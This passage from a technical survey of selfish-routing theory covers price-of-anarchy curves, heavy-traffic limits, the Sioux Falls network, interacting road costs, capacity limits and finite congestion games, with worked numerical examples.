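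The results are much stronger for linear costs. If the same edges lie on fastest routes at two different demands, they do so at every demand in between, because travel times there are weighted averages of the times at the two ends. So once the set of fastest routes changes, the old set never recurs, and the number of breakpoints is finite. Between two breakpoints, λ(r) is a straight line and the ratio is one quadratic function divided by another. The ratio never rises and then falls between them, so its highest value over all demands is always at a breakpoint. On the three roads above, checking demands of 1 and 3 is enough to find the worst ratio, 1.067.

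Checking every breakpoint may still take a lot of work. A network made only of parts joined in series or in parallel has no more breakpoints than edges. But Cominetti and colleagues construct networks with n routes and about 2^(n/2) breakpoints by placing Braess networks inside one another. In one such network with five routes, the ratio rises to 1.14 at a demand of 1, returns to exactly 1 at 2, reaches 1.26 at 4, and is 1 again from 14 onwards. Travellers stop using the innermost route at a demand of 2 and start using it again at 8.

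With other polynomial costs, the ratio can peak at a demand that is not a breakpoint. For example, two parallel roads with costs x and 1 + x² have a single breakpoint, at a demand of 1, where the ratio is 1.23. At a demand of 3, loads of 2 and 1 equalise both the travel times and the marginal costs, so the equilibrium is optimal and the ratio is 1. The ratio then rises to a second, smooth peak of about 1.013 near a demand of 16. With less regular costs, there can be infinitely many breakpoints.

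### Several demands at once

The demands between a city's origins and destinations can change separately. In the simplest case, they all grow by the same factor. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2023), in *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games*, proved O'Hare and colleagues' conjecture for this case, provided that all edge costs have positive slopes. As demand grows past a breakpoint, the slope of the ratio falls if a route joins the fastest ones and rises if a route leaves them.

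The conjecture can fail if demands grow in different proportions, even when each changes at a steady rate. The theorem does not cover the five-road example, in which one demand stays fixed, although the corners in that example turn in the expected direction.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues studied the ratio as a function of all demands together, rather than along a single path of growth. Using the fact that the slopes of the minimum of Φ are again the equilibrium travel times, they proved that the ratio is smooth at almost every combination of demands, meaning that the exceptions have total volume zero. If every edge cost is either constant or has a positive slope throughout, the exceptions lie on countably many smooth surfaces. For two demands, these surfaces are curves, and the ratio can have a corner where the demands cross one. For linear costs, the surfaces are flat and there are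 finitely many of them.

The set of used routes can change without causing a kink in the curve. Wang and colleagues construct a network in which the equilibrium travel time is smooth throughout, even though the demands at which the set of used routes changes make up a positive share of the range.

They also extended the result about the highest ratio. If costs are linear, then over any region of demands that is bounded by flat surfaces and in which travellers use the same set of routes, the ratio is largest on the boundary. Their example has three places, A, B and C. The roads from A to B and from B to C each cost x, where x is the traffic on the road, and a direct road from A to C costs 90 + x. Suppose 30 units travel from A to B, 30 from B to C and 15 from A to C. At equilibrium, all 15 units go through B. Each of the two roads takes 45, so their trip takes 90, the same as the empty direct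 road. The social cost is 4,050. A planner would send all 15 units down the direct road. Their trip would then take 105, but the other 60 units would each take only 30, and the social cost would fall to 3,375. The ratio is therefore 6/5, the largest in its region, and it occurs where the travellers from A to C are about to start using the direct road.

### Heavy traffic

Under heavy traffic, a polynomial cost is close to its highest-power term. With one origin and destination, the edge with the highest power on each route eventually determines the travel time, so nearly all traffic ends up on routes where this power has its lowest value, d. Edges with lower powers take negligible time, and edges with higher powers carry a vanishing share of the traffic. The costs that still matter are all approximately of the form a x^d, so the equilibrium is nearly optimal by the same-power theorem. With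 several origin-destination pairs whose shares of the total demand stay fixed, the pair with the highest d determines the total travel time in the same way.

For polynomials, the price of anarchy therefore tends to 1 as demand grows, whatever the network. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove this for a wider class of costs, using a condition called regular variation. A function g is regularly varying at infinity if, for every x > 0,

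g(tx) / g(t)

tends to a finite positive limit as t grows. For a polynomial of degree d the limit is x^d, and for x² ln(1 + x) it is x². The exponential function fails the test, because doubling a load t multiplies the cost by e^t, which has no limit.

The theorem requires a single regularly varying function g such that, for every edge e, c_e(x)/g(x) tends to a limit, which may be zero or infinite. Every origin-destination pair must have a route on which no edge has an infinite limit. For at least one pair, every route must contain an edge whose limit is above zero. If these conditions hold and each pair's share of the demand stays fixed, the ratio tends to 1.

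The same theorem holds in light traffic, as t and the demand shrink to zero. For polynomials, the lowest powers then matter, so the roles of the roads can reverse. If two roads have costs x and x², nearly everybody takes the first road in heavy traffic and the second in light traffic.

How fast the ratio returns to 1 depends on the gap between the powers. Let M be the total demand, and let d' be the lowest degree above d among the edge costs. Then the ratio is at most

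1 + K₁/M + K₂/M^a, where a = 1 − d/d',

and K₁ and K₂ depend on the network. The last term disappears if no edge has a degree above d. For powers 1 and 2, a is 1/2, so four times as much traffic halves the excess over 1. For powers 3 and 4, a is 1/4, and the same reduction takes sixteen times as much traffic. Two parallel roads with single powers already show that the exponent a cannot be improved.

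Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues conclude that selfish routing is not the real cause of delays in heavy traffic, and that elaborate tolls or rerouting would gain little there. This holds for the percentage loss, but the total time wasted may still grow with traffic. On two roads with travel times x and x² and a demand of M = 100, total travel time is about 9,049 at equilibrium and 8,975 at the optimum. The difference is 0.8 per cent, or about 73 units, but the wasted time grows roughly in proportion to M^(3/2).

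### Uneven growth

At rush hour, traffic to the city centre grows more than traffic between suburbs, so the shares of different trips change. Suppose two groups of drivers use separate roads, with travel times x and x² when the traffic on the road is x. If both groups grow in proportion to M, the second road becomes much slower than the first. If the second group instead grows only like the cube root of M, the travel times grow like M and M^(2/3), and the first road becomes the slower one. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues therefore require the groups that determine the comparison function to keep a non-negligible share of the traffic.

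Without this condition the ratio need not tend to 1. Suppose that one unit of traffic uses Pigou's roads in every odd-numbered period, while an ever larger crowd uses a separate road that takes no time. Total demand grows without limit, but the ratio in those periods stays at 4/3. The example depends on the crowd's road taking no time, because with any fixed positive time the crowd's total travel time would grow until the loss on Pigou's roads was negligible in comparison.

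Wu, Möhring and Chen developed another approach, scalability, which does not start from fixed shares. They divide the loads by the total demand and the costs by a suitable factor that grows with it, then study the game that remains in the limit. On the roads x and x², for example, dividing the costs by M leaves the first road's cost equal to its share of the traffic, while the second road's cost grows without limit unless its share shrinks to zero. In the limit everyone takes the first road, which is both the equilibrium and the optimum. When the limiting game's equilibrium is also its optimum, the original ratio tends to 1. Wang and colleagues note that this method covers arbitrary patterns of growth.

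The same group found a faster rate for BPR costs that share one power d. The price of anarchy's excess over 1 then shrinks at least as fast as 1/M^d, so with the usual fourth power, doubling the traffic once it is heavy cuts the bound on the excess to a sixteenth. The excess can shrink faster than this bound, as it does on O'Hare and colleagues' parallel roads, where d is 1 and the excess falls like 1/M².

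### A network that never becomes efficient

Smooth, convex costs are not enough to bring the ratio back to 1. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show this with three parallel roads whose costs are

x^d (1 + ½ sin(ln x)), x^d, and x^d (1 + ½ cos(ln x)),

where d is a whole number of at least 2. All three costs rise with the load and stay within a factor of 3/2 or 1/2 of x^d. But the wobble around x^d never dies out, because the sine and cosine repeat each time the load grows by a factor of e^(2π), or about 535. For this reason the first and third costs are not regularly varying.

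An empty road takes no time here, so all three roads always carry traffic. At equilibrium, the three costs are equal. At the optimum, the three marginal costs are equal, and dividing them by d + 1 gives

x^d (1 + ½ sin(ln x) + cos(ln x)/(2(d + 1))), x^d, and x^d (1 + ½ cos(ln x) − sin(ln x)/(2(d + 1))).

If the same loads x₁, x₂ and x₃ satisfied both conditions, the extra terms would have to vanish, so cos(ln x₁) and sin(ln x₃) would both be 0. Then ln x₁ and ln x₃ would differ by an odd multiple of π/2. The brackets in the first and third costs would each be 3/2 or 1/2, so the costs could be equal only if x₁^d and x₃^d were equal or differed by a factor of 3. Then d times the difference of the logarithms would be 0 or ±ln 3. But this product would also be an odd multiple of dπ/2, which is at least 3.14 in size, while ln 3 is only 1.10, so the equilibrium is never the optimum.

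Multiplying the demand by e^(2π) multiplies all loads by the same factor and leaves the price of anarchy unchanged. The price of anarchy is continuous in the demand, so it has a minimum over one such cycle, and this minimum is above 1. The price of anarchy therefore keeps oscillating between two values above 1, in both light and heavy traffic.

The waste can still be tiny, with a ratio of only 1.003 when d = 2 and the demand is about 2.82. The cost curve is unrealistic for a real street, but the example shows that the theorem needs a condition on how costs grow.

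### Sioux Falls

Transport researchers often test their methods on a model of the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 nodes, 76 one-way links and 528 origin–destination pairs. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues computed its price of anarchy using BPR costs, mostly of the fourth power. They limited each pair to its five shortest routes and scaled all demands by the same factor.

The ratio is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour. It then rises, and in heavier traffic it declines steadily back towards 1. The real network's median load is about 360,000 trips an hour, well inside the declining part, where the ratio is about 1.005. A planner who controlled every car could therefore save only about 0.5 per cent of the total travel time. The saving is small because the roads are so full that most alternatives are about equally bad. O'Hare and colleagues describe the same three phases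 in curves for Boston, London and New York.

Wang and colleagues examined the Sioux Falls curve in finer detail. They replaced the fourth-power costs with linear ones and increased all demands together. They found 247 breakpoints for the optimum, each with a matching breakpoint for the equilibrium at exactly twice the demand.

With BPR costs, when only the demand from node 10 to node 16 varied, two neighbouring corners appeared, at about 6,421 and 6,654 trips. Travellers from node 10 to node 16 took the direct link throughout and caused neither corner. At the first corner, travellers from node 4 to node 16 stopped using one of their three routes, and at the second, travellers from node 10 to node 7 started using another route.

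## Interacting roads and capacity limits

The theory so far assumes that a road's travel time depends only on its own load and that a road can carry any load. Real roads violate both assumptions. Without these assumptions, some networks have no Beckmann objective, and others have one but have several equilibria with different social costs.

### Where roads interact

Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis*, list three common cases. Drivers joining a motorway wait for a gap in the main traffic, so their delay depends on the loads on both the slip road and the motorway. On a two-lane country road, a car behind a slow vehicle needs a gap in the oncoming traffic to overtake. Lorries and cars share roads but delay each other unequally. Modellers handle this last case by giving each vehicle type its own copy of the network and letting the travel time on each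 copy of a road depend on the loads on both copies. From now on, c_e(x) is the travel time on edge e when the whole network has load pattern x.

### The symmetry condition

The Beckmann objective Φ is the sum of the travel times that travellers would face on joining if they joined the roads one after another. If roads interact, each traveller's time also depends on the traffic already on other roads, so the sum may depend on the order of joining.

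Suppose a small amount of traffic δ joins road e, and then another δ joins road f. Compared with the opposite order, the travellers on f record extra delay from e, and those on e avoid the delay from f. The two totals differ by

δ² (∂c_f/∂x_e − ∂c_e/∂x_f).

Swapping neighbours in the queue repeatedly turns any order of joining into any other. The total is therefore independent of the order if, for every pair of edges and at every load,

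∂c_e/∂x_f = ∂c_f/∂x_e.

The symmetry condition requires that an extra car on e delay traffic on f exactly as much as an extra car on f delays traffic on e. Φ is a line integral of the travel times from the empty network to x, and under this condition it does not depend on the path of integration. A pattern that minimises Φ is then an equilibrium, as before. The averaged cost is now the mean of c_e over the patterns tx, with t running from 0 to 1.

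Three parallel roads with costs x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃ and x₃ + x₁ break the condition, because traffic on the next road delays each road but not vice versa. If each road ends up with one unit of traffic, the recorded times add up to 2.5 when the roads fill in the order 1, 2, 3 and to 3.5 when they fill in the order 3, 2, 1.

A Beckmann objective can fail to exist even when demand is fixed. Suppose that one unit of traffic is on road 1 and moves gradually to road 2, then to road 3, and then back to road 1. During each move, the road that travellers are leaving always takes time 1 and the one they are joining takes less, so every switcher saves time, and the savings add up to 1/2 per move. After three moves the traffic is back where it started, and the savings total 3/2. A Beckmann objective falls by exactly the switchers' savings, so it would need two values, 3/2 apart, for the same distribution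 of traffic, which is impossible.

The averaging formula still gives a cost for each of these roads, but the loads that minimize the total averaged cost need not be the equilibrium. For example, if we add a constant 0.1 to the cost of road 3, the equilibrium loads are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and every road takes 0.7. The total averaged cost is lowest at loads of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, where the roads take 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7.

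Two parallel roads with a fixed demand cannot show the problem. The flow on one road determines the flow on the other, so traffic can return to an earlier state only by going back through the same states. Sheffi (1985), in *Urban Transportation Networks*, uses two roads with costs 2 + 4x₁ + x₂ and 4 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ and a demand of 5 to illustrate a case where the minimisation approach fails. The cross-effects are unequal, but with x₂ = 5 − x₁ the difference between the two costs is 4x₁ − 12, so the equilibrium minimises 2x₁² − 12x₁. The minimum is at x₁ = 3, where both roads have a cost of 16.

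It is doubtful that real roads often satisfy the condition. Sheffi thinks it plausible for opposing traffic on a two-way street, since both directions face the same situation, but Boyles and colleagues find even that case far from clear. The condition clearly fails at a motorway entrance, where the main traffic delays joining cars much more than they delay it. Lorries also probably slow cars more than cars slow lorries, which would violate the condition too.

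### Equilibria without a Beckmann objective

The derivation of the equilibrium inequality did not assume that roads are independent, so the inequality, with c_e(x) in place of c_e(x_e), still holds at the equilibria and only there. *Network Economics* recounts that Smith in 1979 and Dafermos in 1980 made it the basis of the theory for unequal cross-effects. Boyles and colleagues note that an equilibrium exists whenever the costs are continuous. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead of minimizing Φ.

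The Beckmann objective Φ remains useful for computation. The diagonalisation method holds the effects of other roads constant at their present loads, so each road's cost depends only on its own load. It minimises Φ for this simpler problem, updates the effects and repeats. If all 5 units start on the first of Sheffi's two roads, that road's load falls to 3.86, then 3.37, then 3.16, and is within 1 per cent of equilibrium after six rounds.

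The method can fail to converge even if the matrix of cost derivatives is positive definite, which roughly means that each road's own load affects its cost more than the loads of other roads do. Sheffi states that the method provably converges under this condition, but the three cyclic roads are a counterexample. They meet the condition, but if they start with loads of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the loads are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 after two rounds, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 after four, and back at the start after six. They never reach the equilibrium, which has a third of the traffic on each road.

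### Several equilibria

With separate, nondecreasing costs, all equilibria have the same social cost. With interacting costs, this needs a further condition. The costs are strictly monotone if, for any two different load patterns x and y,

sum over all edges e of (c_e(x) − c_e(y))(x_e − y_e) > 0.

Adding the equilibrium inequalities of two equilibria shows that this sum is at most 0, so strictly monotone costs allow only one equilibrium. Uniqueness can fail even when every cost rises with every load. Boyles and colleagues give the example of two parallel roads with costs x₁ + 2x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂ and a demand of 6. With 3 units on each road, both roads have cost 9. With all 6 units on one road, that road has cost 6 and the empty one has cost 12. The even split and the two one-road patterns are therefore all equilibria, with social costs of 54, 36 and 36.

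These costs satisfy the symmetry condition, so Φ exists. It equals 18 when everyone is on the same road and 27 at the even split, which is a maximum. If a few travellers switch roads at the even split, the road they join becomes faster than the one they left, and others follow.

A more realistic example from the same book has 1,800 vehicles an hour and two roads. The long road always takes 300 seconds. The short one takes 120 seconds when empty, but its drivers must give way to traffic from the long road. In one equilibrium everybody takes the short road and needs 182 seconds. In another, 892 vehicles take the long road, their priority slows the short road, and everybody needs 300 seconds. Both are stable. An engineer who speeds up the long road slightly would help drivers in the second equilibrium and nobody in the first. (There is a third equilibrium, with 362 vehicles on the long road,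 but it is unstable.)

Lorries and cars can produce the same effect. Suppose that one unit of cars and one unit of lorries choose between a hilly and a flat road, and that everyone on a road travels at the same speed. The travel time on the flat road is cars plus lorries. On the hilly road a lorry adds ten times as much as a car, so the time is cars plus 10 times lorries. If all the cars take the hilly road and all the lorries take the flat one, both roads take 1, and the social cost of 2 is the lowest possible. This is an equilibrium, but there is another in which all the cars and 9/11 of the lorries take the flat road, while the other 2/11 of the lorries take the hilly one. Both roads then take 20/11, and the social cost is 1.82 times the optimum. With separate linear costs, the ratio could not exceed 1.33.

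The price of anarchy has no upper limit in general. If only lorries caused delay on one road and only cars on the other, the worst equilibrium would put each type on the road that it slows, although swapping them would remove all delay. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018) studies the same problem for a mix of human-driven and autonomous cars. Autonomous cars can drive closer together and so take up less of the road. The paper's bounds on the price of anarchy depend on the degree of the polynomial costs and on how unequally the two kinds of car affect congestion.

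### Bounds for interacting costs

For monotone costs, Correa and colleagues extend the short proof of the worst-case bounds by adding up the errors on all edges before comparing them with the social cost. The number β becomes the largest value of

[sum over all edges e of (c_e(x) − c_e(y)) y_e] / C(x)

over all costs in the class and all nonnegative load patterns x and y. The price of anarchy is again at most 1/(1 − β), and the equilibrium costs no more than an optimum with 1 + β times the traffic. Neither result needs the symmetry condition.

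Linear costs have the form Gx + b, where the entry of the matrix G in row e and column f is the delay that a unit of traffic on f causes on e. If G is symmetric, the sum of the errors is

y · G(x − y) = ¼ x · Gx − (y − x/2) · G(y − x/2).

The last term is nonnegative because the costs are monotone, so β is at most 1/4. This gives another proof of the 4/3 bound that Chau and Sim (2003) derived in *The price of anarchy for non-atomic congestion games with symmetric cost maps*. Symmetric interactions therefore do not raise the worst-case price of anarchy for linear costs.

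Unequal cross-effects do. Perakis (2004), in *User Equilibrium versus System Optimum in Transportation when Costs are Non-separable*, measures the inequality by a number c². Let S be the average of G and its transpose. Then c² is the largest value of

(Gw · S⁻¹Gw) / (w · Sw)

over all vectors w other than 0. It is 1 if G is symmetric and larger otherwise. Perakis proves that the price of anarchy is at most 4/(4 − c²) if c² ≤ 2, and at most c² if c² > 2.

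The smoothness scheme yields both formulas. Completing the square shows that, for any positive λ,

y · Gx ≤ λ y · Gy + (c²/4λ) x · Gx,

which gives a bound of λ/(1 − c²/4λ). This is smallest at λ = c²/2, where it equals c². The constant terms b fit into the inequality only if λ is at least 1, so for c² below 2 the best choice is λ = 1, and the bound is 4/(4 − c²). If no road has a constant term, the bound is c² throughout, as Perakis also found.

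For example, suppose a road has cost x₁ + k x₂ and the road with priority over it has cost x₂, plus constants on both. Then c² is 4/(4 − k²). With k = 1, a car on the main road delays the joining traffic as much as another joining car would, and the bound is 1.5. The bound rises to 2 at k = √2 and grows without limit as k approaches 2, where the costs stop being monotone. This worst-case bound can be far too high for a particular network. The three cyclic roads have a c² of 4, but with the constant of 0.1 on road 3 and a demand of 1, the cost at equilibrium is only 0.5 per cent above the optimum.

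For curved costs, Perakis adds a number A, the largest factor by which the slopes of the costs can differ between two feasible patterns. The bound is 4/(4 − c²A) if c²A is at most 2, and c²A² − 2(A − 1) otherwise. This bound is loose for the steep costs of real roads. The slope of x⁴ grows eightfold between loads of 1 and 2, so even without interaction the bound is 50, compared with an exact worst case of 2.15. If a road may be empty, A is infinite. Han, Sun and Ang (2014) derived bounds that tend to be more accurate by including a further factor, the system's "intrinsic cost".

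### Capacity limits

The BPR formula gives a finite travel time for any load, even one the road could not physically carry. A cost that grows to infinity near capacity avoids this, but Correa and colleagues cite tests in which such costs produced unrealistically long travel times and odd detours. They instead study hard limits, where a traffic pattern is feasible only if no road's load exceeds its capacity.

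With capacity limits, travellers at equilibrium may use routes that take different times, as long as every faster route includes a full road. Suppose 2 units of traffic choose between a road that takes time 1 and has room for one unit, and a road that takes time 2 and has no limit. One unit on each road is an equilibrium, with a social cost of 3, and it is also the optimum.

This accounting leaves out the queue for the fast road. If the fast road's cost is instead 1 + ε/(1 − x), with a tiny ε, travellers join it until it takes 2, the same as the slow road, and the social cost is 4. The split is almost the same as before, and the extra unit of time on the fast road corresponds to waiting in the queue. The optimum still costs only slightly more than 3, so the ratio is close to 4/3.

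With capacity limits, Φ still has a minimum over the feasible patterns, and any pattern that attains it is an equilibrium. The equilibrium inequality holds for this pattern against every feasible pattern, including the optimum. The short proof applies unchanged, so this equilibrium has a cost at most 1/(1 − β) times that of the optimum. The worst-case ratio for the best equilibrium is therefore the same as without limits, for example 4/3 for linear costs.

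The equilibrium that minimises Φ need not have the lowest social cost. In an example by Correa and colleagues, two groups of 2 units each share a central road with room for 2 units. Both of the first group's routes take no time, so its members have no preference between them. The second group can take the central road, which takes it time x when x of its units use the road, or another route that always takes 1. Φ is lowest when one unit of the second group takes the central road, and the social cost is then 2. But if 1.5 units of the first group take the central road, only half a unit of the second group fits, and the social cost falls to 1.75.

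Other equilibria can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose Braess's network with the free link has a capacity of half a unit on each of the two congestible edges, and a direct road from s to t that always takes time M. The optimum for one unit of traffic sends half along each of the old routes, at a cost of 3/2. Suppose instead that half a unit takes the route over the free link. These drivers each take time 1, but they fill both congestible edges, so the other half unit must take the direct road. This is an equilibrium because no driver can switch to a faster route with spare capacity, and its social cost is (M + 1)/2. With M = 10, this is about 3.7 times the optimum, and the ratio grows without limit as M increases.

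### Costs that jump

A capacity limit acts like a travel time that jumps to infinity. With smaller jumps, the result depends on the travel time at the jump. Correa and colleagues take an example from Florian and Hearn in which 2 units of traffic choose between two roads. With load x, the first road takes time x, and the second takes x if x is below 1 and x + 1 otherwise. Φ is lowest with one unit on each road, because the travel time at a single point does not affect an integral. The roads then take 1 and 2, so travellers leave the second road. Once any have left, it is the faster road again, so no equilibrium exists.

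If the second road kept its lower time of 1 at a load of exactly 1, the even split would be an equilibrium. More generally, Correa and colleagues show that if every nondecreasing cost takes its lower value at each jump, the minimum of Φ is an equilibrium in the sense that nobody gains by switching. The bound 1/(1 − β) still holds, provided that the equilibrium travel time in β takes the upper value at the jump.

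Without that assumption the bound can fail. Their example has two parallel roads and one unit of traffic, and Φ is lowest when everyone takes a road whose cost jumps to 4/3 at full load. The social cost at that minimum is 16/9 (about 1.78) times what a planner can approach, but even a more pessimistic version of β gives a bound of only 12/7 (about 1.71).

Jumps in cost can also improve selfish routing. If Pigou's narrow road took longer than 1 at any load above 1/2, half of the travellers would stay on the long road, and the equilibrium would be the optimum. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* applies this idea to parallel roads with linear costs. Suitable jumps lower the worst-case ratio below 4/3, and to 5/4 or less for two roads, whereas raising the costs continuously cannot lower it.

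## Finitely many travellers

Wardrop's model treats every traveller as negligibly small, which does not suit a few lorries on a mountain road or a handful of large data transfers on one link. Suppose instead that a finite number of travellers each take one route, and let c_e(n) be the travel time on edge e when n travellers use it. A traffic pattern is an equilibrium if no traveller can shorten their own trip by changing route while the others keep theirs. A traveller who joins an edge with n users takes time c_e(n + 1) to cross it, and this added 1 causes most of the differences from the continuous model. In some examples below, a "route" is a permitted set of roads that need not form a path.

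### Rosenthal's function

In 1973, the economist Robert Rosenthal replaced the integral in the Beckmann objective with a sum:

R = sum over all edges e of [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + ... + c_e(n_e)],

where n_e is the number of travellers on edge e. Suppose that one traveller changes route. On each edge they leave, the sum loses its last term, c_e(n_e), which is the time they were spending there. On each edge they join, it gains c_e(n_e + 1), the time they now spend there. Edges on both routes keep their loads. So R changes by exactly the change in that traveller's own travel time.

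Any pattern that minimises R is therefore an equilibrium, because a traveller who could gain by switching would lower R further. A minimum exists, since there are only finitely many patterns. If travellers switch one at a time, always to a faster route, R falls at every step, so no pattern recurs and the process ends at an equilibrium.

The discrete averaged cost is

ĉ_e(n) = [c_e(1) + ... + c_e(n)] / n,

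and R is the total averaged cost, the sum of n_e ĉ_e(n_e). The inverse operation gives the discrete marginal cost, n c_e(n) − (n − 1) c_e(n − 1), which is the increase in total time when the nth traveller joins the road. For the cost n, the averaged cost is (n + 1)/2 and the marginal cost is 2n − 1.

### What does not carry over

In the continuous model, every equilibrium minimises the Beckmann objective. With finitely many travellers, an equilibrium may have a higher R than another pattern, because lowering R may require two travellers to switch routes together when neither would gain by switching alone.

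Suppose that two travellers share three roads, a, b and c, each with cost n − 1, so a traveller alone on a road needs no time. The first may take a and b together, or c alone. The second may take a and c together, or b alone. If both choose the route that includes a, they delay each other there and each needs time 1. Neither gains by switching alone, since the first would meet the second on c, and the second would meet the first on b. This is an equilibrium with R = 1 and social cost 2. If both switched, R and the social cost would both be 0.

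The ratio now depends on which equilibrium one compares with the optimum. By convention, the price of anarchy is the ratio for the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability is the ratio for the best.

The same-power theorem also fails. With the cost n, an edge adds n² to the social cost but n(n + 1)/2 to R, and the ratio between them varies with n. It is 1 for one traveller, 4/3 for two and 1.82 for ten. *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing* (Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with two travellers and two roads whose costs are (2 + ε)n and n, for a tiny ε > 0. In the only equilibrium, both travellers take the second road and need time 2 each, because the first road would take 2 + ε. The social cost is 4, but it would be 3 + ε with one traveller on each road, so even the best equilibrium has nearly 4/3 times the optimal social cost. In the continuous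 model, the equilibrium is always optimal for these two costs.

A discrete version of the theorem holds for costs of a different form,

c(n) = a (n − 1)(n − 2)···(n − d).

For these costs, n c(n) grows by (d + 1) c(n + 1) when one more traveller joins, so the averaged cost is exactly c(n)/(d + 1). For d = 1 the cost is a(n − 1), so only the other travellers cause delay. If all edges have costs of this form with the same d, R is the social cost divided by d + 1, and a pattern that minimises R is a social optimum. The best equilibrium is then optimal, but other equilibria can be worse. The three-road example has such costs with d = 1, and its bad equilibrium has social cost 2, while the optimum has social cost 0.

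### The best equilibrium

The comparison of averaged and actual costs still works for an equilibrium that minimises R. Suppose the costs are polynomials of degree d with nonnegative coefficients. The sum 1^j + 2^j + ... + n^j is at least the integral of t^j from 0 to n, which is n^(j+1)/(j + 1), so R is at least C/(d + 1). R is also at most C, because costs do not fall as the load rises. If x minimises R and y is a social optimum, the same chain of inequalities as in the continuous model shows that the cost of x is at most d + 1 times the optimum. The same bound therefore holds for the best equilibrium.

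The argument requires only that R(x) is at most R(y), so it covers every equilibrium that travellers can reach from the optimum by switching one at a time to faster routes. The guarantee therefore holds when a planner can start travellers at the optimum but cannot make them stay there. Equilibria where R is higher than R(y) may have a higher total cost.

For linear costs the bound is 2, and the exact value is 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.577. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, got close to it by using the equilibrium condition a second time. No traveller gains by switching to their route in y, and adding up these conditions gives a discrete form of the equilibrium inequality:

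C(x) ≤ sum over all edges e of c_e(x_e + 1) y_e.

For costs of the form a_e n, the two available facts are then

sum of a_e x_e(x_e + 1) ≤ sum of a_e y_e(y_e + 1) and sum of a_e x_e² ≤ sum of a_e y_e(x_e + 1).

Adding them with equal weights gives a bound of 1.6. Caragiannis and colleagues (2010), in the journal version of their paper, used weights of 0.464 for the first and 0.536 for the second. Since the loads are whole numbers, this gives C(x) ≤ 0.072 C(x) + 1.464 C(y), and so a bound of 1.464/0.928, or about 1.577. Constant terms do not change this bound.

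Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had already built games that approach this value as the number of travellers grows. A small case of their construction has four travellers and four shared roads, each of which takes time n when n travellers use it. Each traveller also has a private road that takes 5 + ε, for some small ε > 0. Traveller i can take either the private road followed by shared road i, or the other three shared roads. If k of the other travellers take their shared routes, traveller i's shared route takes k + 6 and the private route takes k + 6 + ε, so the shared route is faster whatever the others do. When all four take their shared routes, every shared road carries three travellers, each trip takes 9, and the total is 36. If all four took their private routes, each trip would take 6 + ε, for a total of just over 24. The only equilibrium therefore costs almost 1.5 times the optimum,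 more than the 4/3 that linear costs allow in the continuous model.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, for linear costs, the best equilibrium costs at most 4/3 times the optimum if each traveller uses a single road. The ratio in their two-road example approaches this bound.

### The worst equilibrium

An equilibrium with a high R satisfies only the equilibrium inequality. In *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias combine it with the fact that

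y(x + 1) ≤ x²/3 + 5y²/3 for all whole numbers x and y ≥ 0.

This gives C(x) ≤ C(x)/3 + 5C(y)/3 for linear costs, so the price of anarchy is at most 5/2. The smoothness parameters are λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein presented a proof of the same bound at the same conference.

Three travellers are enough to reach a price of anarchy of 5/2. They share six roads, h₁, h₂, h₃, g₁, g₂ and g₃, each with cost n when n travellers use it. Traveller i has a short route, consisting of h_i and g_i, and a detour, consisting of g_(i+1), h_(i−1) and h_(i+1), with the numbering running in a circle. If all three take their short routes, each is alone and needs time 2, so the social cost is 6. If all three take the detour, each h road carries two travellers and each g road one, so everyone needs 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A traveller who switched to the short route would be the third on h_i and the second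 on g_i, and would still need 3 + 2 = 5. The detours are therefore an equilibrium, with social cost 15.

The short routes are also an equilibrium, so the best ratio in this game is 1. With only two travellers, the worst ratio for any linear costs is 2. If all N travellers have the same set of routes, the worst ratio is (5N − 2)/(2N + 1), which is 1.6 for two travellers and 2.29 for ten. Even when each traveller uses only one road, Caragiannis and colleagues found games with ratios arbitrarily close to 5/2. If the roads are also identical, the worst ratio falls to about 2.012.

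For polynomial costs of degree d, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias show that the ratio of the worst equilibrium's total travel time to the optimum grows roughly like d^d, while the best equilibrium's ratio is at most d + 1. If a road with n users has travel time n^d, a traveller who joins one other user there multiplies the travel time by 2^d, so steep costs can keep everyone on bad routes.

The bound of 5/2 requires costs of the form an + b in which b is not negative. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that without this condition the ratio has no upper limit, even if every travel time is positive. Costs with negative b arise in ordinary settings. For example, a machine that needs one second for each task and one second to reset between tasks has a cost of 2n − 1 for n tasks.

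### Unequal travellers and firms

Like the Beckmann objective, R adds up the times recorded by travellers who join each road one after another. When all travellers are the same size, the order does not matter, and whoever switches can count as the last to join. When sizes differ, the order can matter. For example, suppose a car of size 1 and a lorry of size 2 join a road with cost x², where x is the total size of its users, and each recorded time is multiplied by the traveller's size. If the car joins first, the total is 1 · 1 + 2 · 9 = 19. If the lorry joins first, it is 2 · 4 + 1 · 9 = 17. With linear costs the two totals are equal, so a function like Rosenthal's still exists, and an equilibrium does too.

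With other costs, there may be no equilibrium. One example has two roads with cost x² and two with cost 4.5x. The car and the lorry each have two routes, and each route uses one road of each kind. The routes overlap so that the two vehicles always share exactly one road, and either vehicle can change which kind of road they share by switching routes.

| Shared road | Car's time | Lorry's time |
|---|---|---|
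| Cost x² | 9 + 4.5 = 13.5 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Cost 4.5x | 13.5 + 1 = 14.5 | 13.5 + 4 = 17.5 |

The car is faster if they share a road with cost x², and the lorry is faster if they share the other kind, so one of them always wants to switch.

For linear costs, travellers of unequal sizes raise the worst ratio only from 2.5 to (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618. For steeper costs, even the best equilibrium can be bad. *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (2018) constructs games with a single equilibrium, where a typical road carries a block of travellers instead of the one traveller it carries in the optimum.

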